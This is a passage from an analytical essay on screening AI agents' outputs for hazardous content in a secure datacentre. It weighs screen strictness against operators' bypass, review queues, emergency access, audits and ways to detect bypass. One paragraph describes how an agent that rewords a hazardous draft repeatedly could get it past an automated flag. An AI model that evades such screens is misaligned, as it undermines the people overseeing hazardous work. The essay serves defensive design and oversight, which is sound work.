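- If both are moderately expensive, it introduces the control and tolerates some bypass.
- If both are too expensive, it does not introduce the control.

Some users can thus still bypass the control even when an organisation has chosen sensibly. For example, if training costs 3x²/2 and enforcement costs 1.5y²/2, about 21% of users still bypass the control under the best combination in the model, and the control is barely worth having.

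Training and enforcement also make each other more effective while some users still bypass the screen. Enforcement makes bypass a bad choice for the average user, and training then brings more users close to that average. If training becomes more expensive, the best policy is to reduce both. Once the organisation has eliminated bypass, it can use more of one and less of the other.

This result depends on an assumption that is doubtful for a datacentre whose screen often blocks harmless work. Dey and colleagues assume that c is negative, meaning that the average user would rather comply even without enforcement. They reason that a control is of little value if most users gain from bypassing it. But with frequent wrong blocks, most users could gain from bypassing the screen. If c − y is positive, more training raises k, because better-informed operators move closer to an average that favours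 bypass. So a course can correct an operator's belief that most blocks are wrong only if that belief is false.

The model isn't backed by data and doesn't include different levels of strictness. Its k is the share of people who bypass a control, whereas h is a share of hazardous outputs, so k can't simply replace h in the leakage formula. But the model shows why an organisation should choose a control's strictness together with the effort it puts into preventing bypass. A datacentre that can manage only light enforcement may need a milder screen than one that can watch its staff closely.

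### Strictness behind physical barriers

One argument for a strict screen is that its mistakes are easier to correct. A manager who finds the screen too strict can relax it next month and release the files that are waiting, but nobody can recall instructions for a dangerous pathogen once they have spread. When the right setting is uncertain, it therefore seems wise to err on the side of strictness.

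Supporters of strictness can also argue that h is at least partly under the datacentre's control. An isolated datacentre can require two people in sensitive areas, inspect what staff carry and limit how fast data can leave, whereas a hospital can't search its doctors or follow them from room to room. If these barriers held h at 2% under every setting, the strict screen would let out about 0.15 hazardous outputs a week and the moderate one about 0.35.

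A stricter screen would then prevent about one hazardous release every five weeks, but would also cause about 149 more wrong blocks each week. This is worthwhile if a hazardous release does more than about 760 times as much harm as a wrong block. A release that could lead to many deaths easily exceeds that threshold, but one that gives modest help to somebody who already has most of the knowledge may not.

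The barriers also don't have to be perfect. The strict screen remains better than the original moderate one, where h is 5%, as long as h under the strict screen stays below 8.8%. Starting with a strict screen also interrupts fewer projects than tightening it later.

However, physical barriers can't stop an operator from repeating a result from memory, so the case for strictness is strongest for large datasets and long programs and weaker for short findings.

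A strict screen also needs enough reviewers. It would flag about 204 files a week, which at two hours each would occupy about ten reviewers full-time, compared with nearly three under the moderate setting. Even with h at 2% for both settings, the strict screen would lose its advantage if overloaded reviewers released more than about 4% of the hazardous files it flagged, while reviewers under the moderate setting released none.

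Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hard blocks "should be used extremely judiciously", and only where there is no alternative. His example was a doctor who prescribes isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The harm is severe and a legitimate reason for the order is very unlikely. Similar reasoning could justify a datacentre's absolute block on complete instructions for a known weapon, but not on every paper that names a dangerous virus.

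### Moderation and the release log

People can favour a moderate screen and still think hazardous releases are unacceptable, because the case for moderation depends on which releases the organisation can later find. If the screen misses a file, the release log records who submitted it and when it left, but if an operator takes out a blocked file, the log records only the block.

The table uses the same invented settings, with the added assumptions that staff act after a block and that they take out the same share of blocked harmless files as of blocked hazardous ones.

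| Setting | Hazardous outputs released with a log entry, per week | Hazardous outputs taken out without one, per week | Harmless outputs taken out without one, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 1.24 | 50 |

About half of the hazardous work that gets past the moderate screen leaves a release record, compared with 4% for the strict one. A manager who looked only at the release log would think the strict screen was five times as safe, because the log would contain 0.05 hazardous releases a week under the strict screen and 0.25 under the moderate one.

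The records matter even if the same number of hazardous outputs get out under both screens. When staff judge well and 0.30 hazardous outputs a week get out under either screen, the moderate screen leaves a record of about 84% of them and the strict one about 17%. If security staff later recognise a hazard in a recorded file, they can find its recipients, check other work from the same project and correct the screen. If an operator took the file out secretly, security staff may not know there is anything to look for.

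A log entry does little good once a file that could help someone start a pandemic is public, which is a good argument for strictness with the worst hazards. But many outputs go first to a small group of colleagues, and a record could help security staff reach them before the file spreads further. The record also helps prevent similar releases, which matters because this decision will come up thousands of times in a datacentre.

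A strict setting may also be harder to reverse than its supporters expect, because operators who have set up side channels may keep using them after the screen is loosened. So the argument for starting strict is convincing only if the barriers prevent side channels during the strict period.

A moderate screen seems better for short results unless the datacentre has direct evidence that h is low. The case for a strict screen is stronger for large files, because the barriers are more effective, and for the few kinds of output that could cause irreversible harm, because the stakes are higher. These judgements depend on a quantity that has not been measured, and good measurements could overturn them.

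### How bypass rises with false positives

Nobody has measured how h changes as a screen blocks more harmless work, so the 25% in the strict setting and the 5% in the moderate one are guesses. The false-positive rate is 15 percentage points higher in the strict setting. The strict screen is better if this increase raises h by less than 3.8 points, or about a quarter of a point for every extra point of false positives.

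The shape of the relationship between wrong blocks and bypass matters as well as its size. Bypass might rise steadily with each additional wrong block. If operators have a compliance budget, bypass might hardly change until wrong blocks exhaust that budget, and then jump. It might also level off if most staff would never break the rule, however often the screen wrongly blocked them. A datacentre that tested only two mild settings could see no difference between them and wrongly conclude that a much stricter one would be safe too.

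Decades of medical research on alerts haven't produced a ready-made measure. Ray and Wilson (2026) reviewed earlier systematic reviews and found that researchers had poorly defined the criteria for identifying alert fatigue. Even a good measure of alert fatigue wouldn't show how often people bypass a block.

A test would need a manageable number of files. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a bypass share of 5% from one of 8.8%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 700 blocked files under each setting. The 1,000-output datacentre would produce that many in about 13 weeks under the moderate setting and in less than four under the strict one. The test would need more files than this in practice, because one operator's decisions about different files are not independent.

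Nearly all of those files would be harmless, however, so the result would show how often staff take out harmless work. The formula requires the share of hazardous work that they take out, which may be lower if staff recognise danger or higher if hazardous projects have more urgent deadlines. Measuring that share directly would take years because there are only five hazardous outputs a week.

Staff also have good reason to hide the bypasses that the researchers want to count. Suppose a datacentre adopts the strict screen and its staff take 25% of hazardous outputs round it, but its audits detect only one bypass in five. The measured share would be 5%. Management would calculate that 0.30 hazardous outputs were leaving each week, when the true figure was 1.29, and conclude that the strict screen was safer than the original moderate one.

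## Ways to keep staff inside the review process

A datacentre can try to reduce bypass before it knows exactly how common it is. Quicker, more accurate reviews and official exceptions for urgent or unusual work would leave operators with less to gain from avoiding the screen. Barriers make it harder to take anything out. Secure data services and hospitals already use most of these remedies, but few have measured how well they work.

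### Queues in secure data services

Before a table or graph can leave a secure data service, staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person in the confidential records. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, interviewed staff from 22 of these services, mostly in the UK. None reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities about. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because services can't report leaks that nobody has noticed, and only 22 of the 73 operators contacted took part.

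A check can be quick even when the wait for clearance is long. The *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), from SACRO, a UK project to automate part of this work, estimates that one output should take minutes to check. Clearance can still take ten days in some facilities because so many requests are waiting.

The queue could be worse at a datacentre. If each file took two hours to review, two full-time reviewers could read only 40 of the 54.5 files flagged each week in the earlier case. The backlog would grow by 14.5 files a week, and after ten weeks a newly flagged file would wait more than three and a half weeks. A third reviewer would raise capacity to 60 files a week and stop the backlog from growing.

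Some services ration release requests. One allows only two releases for a student's degree project, and others charge more for frequent use. Rationing shortens the queue, but in a datacentre it would leave operators with finished work and no approved way to release it.

Sorting the queue may help more. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024), a guide for data services, suggests that researchers submit routine outputs separately from difficult ones, so that software or junior staff can handle the routine ones. If 60% of the datacentre's flagged files needed only 20 minutes each, the weekly reading time would fall from 109 hours to about 55. But an operator in a hurry has a reason to call a difficult file routine, so reviewers would have to sort the files themselves or check a sample of the operators' sorting. Green and colleagues knew of no service that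 required researchers to sort their own requests.

### Fixed rules and reviewers' judgement

Principles-based checking treats limits as a starting point and lets researchers ask for exceptions, whereas rules-based checking applies fixed limits without negotiation. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, a researcher asking for an exception must show that the output doesn't reveal anyone's data, that it is important and that the request is exceptional. The checker has the final say. All the major UK services in social science and public health use principles-based checking, except Northern Ireland's.

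Green and colleagues think fixed rules generally suit research badly. They argue that every rules-based service makes informal exceptions, which can lead to unequal treatment because nobody has written down who qualifies. Alves and Ritchie (2020), in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, add that the principles-based approach encourages researchers to accept the process. They base this on a model of customer demand, so they don't measure how many researchers would break a fixed rule.

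A fixed rule against naming certain viruses might block the liver paper permanently, whereas a reviewer with discretion could release it after the operator explained that the virus can no longer multiply. But discretion usually takes longer because people have to review outputs by hand, as HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs* acknowledges. It could also favour operators who argue well, so it shouldn't extend to the few kinds of output that deserve an absolute block.

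### Automated advice before submission

SACRO's software gives researchers advice while they work. They add a short prefix to their usual commands, and the software checks each table as they produce it. If a table shows only one Asian man who has had a heart attack, the software marks it red, because readers might identify him. The researcher can combine some of the groups, drop the table or explain why it should be released anyway. A human checker then sees the automated result and decides what to release.

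Having researchers correct problems before they join the queue could reduce both wrong blocks and waiting time. According to the SACRO statement, checking should become faster and some services could use one checker instead of two, but the statement gives no measured saving. It also recommends monitoring the error rates of both people and software. Members of the public consulted by the project wanted checkers trained to stay attentive even when the software reports no problem.

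The same approach is riskier for hazardous research. Combining two groups in a table makes the man harder to identify, but rewording a paper may remove the flag and leave a dangerous method intact. If each rewrite of a hazardous draft had an independent 5% chance of passing, an agent that tried ten versions would have about a 40% chance of getting one through. A datacentre could reduce this risk by recording every version and showing the reviewer the earlier warnings, although harmless papers would then carry those warnings too. It would be safer to use automated advice to request missing facts, such as the exact strain of a virus.

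Nine of the 22 participants Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms, software and scripts were very hard to check, because someone could hide personal data inside them. Fourteen of 19 services allowed researchers to export source code, but Kavianpour and colleagues consider it unrealistic to check a substantial software project manually. The services' practice offers little reassurance about large programs written by AI agents.

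### Training, reasons and deadlines

Green and colleagues report that training researchers significantly affects how well output checking works. Their guide draws on published research and a meeting of 20 people from 15 organisations, so some of its advice is professional opinion. They favour interactive training. If a researcher still resists, they suggest first pointing out that "it's your own time you're wasting".

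In a datacentre, training could teach operators which details a reviewer needs and how to request an urgent decision. The operator in the earlier example who had a paper due on Monday might then have known about the urgent form. But training can't shorten a nine-day queue, and operators who learn to write perfect submissions may become more annoyed when the screen still blocks their work.

A reason for refusal should help the researcher correct the output and avoid the same problem next time. Green and colleagues recommend a phone call when a checker suspects an output is fine but needs clarification. They also let checkers approve part of a request. A datacentre reviewer could similarly release a paper without one section, so the operator can use most of it.

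Explaining in detail why a file was held is more dangerous in a datacentre than in a data service. Telling an operator exactly which passage makes a method hazardous could show a thief which part is most useful, or help someone disguise it. A reviewer can still say whether the file lacks information, is waiting for a specialist or will stay inside permanently. An operator who knows that a virologist will read the file on Thursday can at least plan around the delay.

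Turnaround targets should make waits more predictable. Green and colleagues imagine a service that clears 85% of outputs in one day and 10% in three days, while the other 5% take an indefinite time. The service could promise to reply within three days, even if only to say that a difficult output needs longer. Counting all the slower outputs as three days gives an average of 1.3 days, so the service could set an internal target of two days. Green and colleagues advise against a generous target "just in case", because response times tend to grow until they reach it.

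Their guide allows services to leave the hardest 5% out of their regular figures. A datacentre trying to predict bypass shouldn't do that, because operators with the longest waits have the strongest reason to avoid the screen. It should record how long each file waits for a final decision, regardless of interim replies. It should also check the quality of decisions.

### Appeals and vetted access

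HDR UK requires secure data services to provide an appeals process and record how they reach their decisions. In a datacentre, a different reviewer should hear the appeal, because the first would have to admit a mistake to reverse the decision. The appeal also needs a deadline, or the file may just wait in a second queue.

Appeals correct only decisions to withhold harmless work, because nobody outside the review team is likely to complain when a reviewer releases something hazardous. A reviewer who wants to avoid operators' appeals could therefore become too lenient. Rereading a random sample of released work would counter this pressure, though it would take some of reviewers' time.

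Vetted access gives approved people fewer restrictions than everyone else. OpenAI lets eligible researchers apply for "Trusted Access" when its safeguards block biological work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan complained that they could not get it. The researcher paid for a personal account, and the university had no institutional one. The safeguards had blocked a question about changes in acidity inside infected cells, and the researcher wrote that the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services".

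Nobody has verified the complaint, and people who got access easily had less reason to join the discussion. But if the account is accurate, the exception failed because of the researcher's paperwork, and the work moved elsewhere. A US doctoral student in the same discussion proposed checking individuals' backgrounds, qualifications and publications every year instead.

A datacentre has already vetted its operators, so it could avoid that administrative problem, but vetting doesn't make a paper safe to publish. Vetting is more useful for limited sharing, such as sending a blocked paper to three named specialists in another secure facility. It could also support approved AI tools inside the datacentre, so fewer operators would take questions about blocked work to outside systems.

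Some data services have tried a similar staged release, in which researchers could take out intermediate results after a light check and the services checked the final version before publication. Green and colleagues report that researchers mostly followed this system, although they regularly presented unchecked final results to the public by mistake. The guide now recommends a single check, partly because services had made the first check so strict that they were doing the work twice. A datacentre's limited release could also become slower over time and lose its purpose.

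### Emergency access that becomes routine

Hospitals often let staff override access controls in an emergency, because a patient may need treatment before anyone can change a doctor's permissions. The doctor gives a reason and continues, and the hospital audits the decision later. This is often called "breaking the glass".

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, examined a system at a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law allowed only certain specialists to read patients' genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and had to select a reason before continuing. By the end of 2012, staff outside the authorised group had made 5,608 attempts and had gone ahead in 55% of them.

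The warning may have prevented some unnecessary access, but the log didn't record why people gave up or whether they asked a colleague for the information instead. Overriding the control had also become the usual way to open a report, accounting for 84% of successful attempts. About a third of those who overrode it wrote their own reason. Around half of these said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test, so the authorised group was probably too small.

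The preset reasons were less informative. One of the three heaviest users overrode the control 131 times and always chose the option saying that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. An auditor would learn little from these entries except that someone should have checked the list of authorised users.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found the same pattern in another hospital's records. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons were preset or uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was not feasible. The more informative reasons helped the researchers identify what the ordinary permissions should have allowed.

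Auditing after the fact can fail even when the rules require it. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells organisations to document and follow up every case in which staff give themselves access. But *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every log entry, and that auditing even a few per cent would be a very large job. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports more than four million access records from one week at the University of Michigan Health System. It proposes software that finds an ordinary explanation for most accesses, so that staff need to examine only the rest.

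A datacentre would have a much smaller log. If each of the 20 operators used an emergency release once a month, spending two hours auditing each release would take 40 hours a month. The greater problem is that an audit comes too late if a hazardous paper is already public.

Files released in an emergency should go only to named recipients, and somebody should read them first. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes that emergency accounts have no permanent access, that several people approve each request, and that every use immediately alerts security staff. The paper argues for this design but gives no measured results. Getting several approvals could take too long in an emergency, so the datacentre would need approvers on call. If operators request emergency releases every week, the manager should treat this as evidence that the ordinary queue is too slow.

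### Barriers and their costs

One way to make bypassing review harder is to limit who can read withheld work. If only two of 20 operators can open a blocked paper, the other 18 can't repeat its contents unless one of those two tells them. Investigators also have fewer people to question if the result appears outside. But colleagues who can't read the paper can't find its mistakes or support an appeal, and the project may stop when both readers are away.

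Green and colleagues recommend letting members of a project share screens so they can discuss results without requesting as many intermediate releases. They consider the risk low because someone who glances at a screen can't search the whole dataset. However, a glance could be enough to learn a short hazardous result. A datacentre might still let the project's own members discuss blocked work in a room inside the secure area, which would partly meet the need that leads people to discuss it elsewhere. Neither arrangement stops members from talking about the work later.

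Separating the operator's role from the reviewer's also makes it harder to bypass review. The person who decides on release shouldn't need the paper or answer to a manager whose deadline depends on the paper. However, a reviewer from outside the project needs time to understand it. One extra hour per flagged file would add 54.5 hours a week, or about 1.4 full-time jobs.

Independent reviewers may also refuse too much. Green and colleagues warn that checkers have an incentive to over-protect outputs, and that an outside contractor might reject all but the best files so that it can process as many as possible. Independent review therefore works better if someone also counts wrong refusals, but it does nothing about files that operators never submit.

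A datacentre can also require two people for every transfer. No published study appears to measure how much staff time this takes in output checking. If a second person spends five minutes on each of 1,000 weekly transfers, the rule takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. Grouping the files into one 30-minute session each weekday would reduce that to 2.5 hours, but files could wait a day, and the second person would have about nine seconds per file, which is enough to compare its name with the release log but far too little to read it.

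The rule also works only if two different people use the two logins. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's state auditor, found that employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords at two of four hospital trusts. An operator with a colleague's password could approve both halves of a transfer. Requiring both people to be physically present would prevent this, but they could still agree to break the rule, and one of them could repeat a result from memory.

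Having a second reviewer read each file is more useful but takes more staff time. Green and colleagues recommend two checkers who work in sequence, so that the second reads only what the first approves. This saves some effort in a data service, but it would save little at the datacentre, where most flagged files are harmless. If the first reviewer withheld 90% of the hazardous files and approved all the others, the second would still have to read about 50 of the 54.5 flagged files, which would take 100 hours a week.

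A second reviewer who caught 90% of what the first missed would prevent about 0.43 hazardous releases a week. Each release prevented would take roughly 235 hours, which is reasonable for the worst hazards. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, but the second may trust the first's approval and read less carefully. The extra wait could also increase bypass. In the leakage model, with the moderate screen, the second reviewer's benefit would disappear if bypass of hazardous files rose from 5% to about 13.6%.

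### Signs of bypass

Green and colleagues found little evidence or agreement about which measures a data service should collect. A datacentre would need several, because none is complete by itself.

The reversal rate on appeals can be a misleading measure of how often reviewers wrongly withhold files. Suppose reviewers withhold ten files, operators appeal four of those decisions, and a second reviewer reverses three. The reversal rate is 75%, but even if the second reviewer is always right, reviewers could have wrongly withheld anywhere from 30% to 90% of the ten files, because nobody has reconsidered the other six. A second review of a random sample of the unappealed files would narrow that range. It could also find mistakes that people such as Timothy Edgar accept to avoid trouble.

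Anonymous reporting could reveal bypasses that leave no electronic trace. Operators would describe which outputs they took out without screening and why, and the organisation would promise not to punish honest reports. Colleagues who fear an overreaction, as some did in Jack Teixeira's unit, might then report bypasses sooner. The promise shouldn't cover theft or deliberate harm, and security staff would still need enough detail to identify a hazardous release.

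Anonymity is weak in a group of 20, because a description of the project may identify the operator. An organisation can instead ask everyone whether they bypassed the screen last month and have each person secretly toss a coin before answering. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and the others answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but analysts can estimate the overall share by doubling the proportion of yes answers and subtracting one. With 20 people the estimate is very rough. If 30% had bypassed the screen, the 95% margin of error would be about 42 percentage points either way, so the method is more suitable for a large organisation or for surveys repeated over a long period.

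A datacentre can also compare the work its agents produce with the work that operators submit for review. The system can count finished files without relying on anyone to report them. If agents produce 1,000 papers and programs a week and operators submit 900, the other 100 need an explanation. Operators may have abandoned them or still be working on them. Files that an operator opened repeatedly but never submitted deserve more attention than those nobody opened.

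This comparison misses bypass that happens after a block, because the operator has already submitted the file. An audit can find some of those cases by tracing a random sample of results from the group's papers, talks and public code to entries in the release log. Copies of released files make this easier, and 13 of the 19 services that answered Kavianpour and colleagues on this point kept them. Some participants also said they could not see what researchers had done inside the system because of gaps in their audit trails.

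If three results in a sample of 100 had no matching release, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Some of the three might be innocent, since an operator can get the same result independently from public data. The audit would also miss anything someone passed on privately. It therefore gives a minimum for the results that staff made public, and it can't replace h, the share of hazardous outputs that staff take round the screen.

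### Why blocked submissions fall

If the screen's weekly blocks fall from about 55 to 30, operators may have stopped submitting the files they expect it to block, abandoned those projects, or learned to write in a way that avoids flags. Management could therefore be wrong to congratulate the team that maintains the screen.

The datacentre can tell some of these explanations apart by running the same set of harmless and hazardous test files through the screen before and after the fall. If the new version blocks fewer of the harmless files and still catches the hazardous ones, the screen has improved. If its results haven't changed, the fall must come from a change in what operators submit.

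| Possible cause | Fixed test files | Finished work that operators submit |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate screen | Fewer harmless files blocked, hazardous ones still caught | Little change |
| Screen that is merely more lenient | Fewer harmless and hazardous files blocked | Little change |
| Operators abandon or bypass risky-looking work | No change | Smaller share |
| Operators disguise content | No change | Little change |

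The total number of submissions isn't enough to detect whether operators are withholding files from the screen. If they hold back only the 25 files most likely to be blocked, submissions fall from 1,000 to 975, which could easily be normal variation. But blocks fall by almost half, so the screen seems much more accurate than before.

The datacentre could run the screen on everything the agents finish, whether or not anyone submits it. If the screen would flag 55 of the finished files but only 30 of the submitted ones, operators are holding back 25 files of the kind it tends to block. Security staff could then look for those results in outside papers and talks. Finding some of them would be strong evidence of bypass. If none appeared, the operators might have abandoned the work or shared it only in private, and asking them in confidence why they stopped submitting it would probably reveal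 more than another search.
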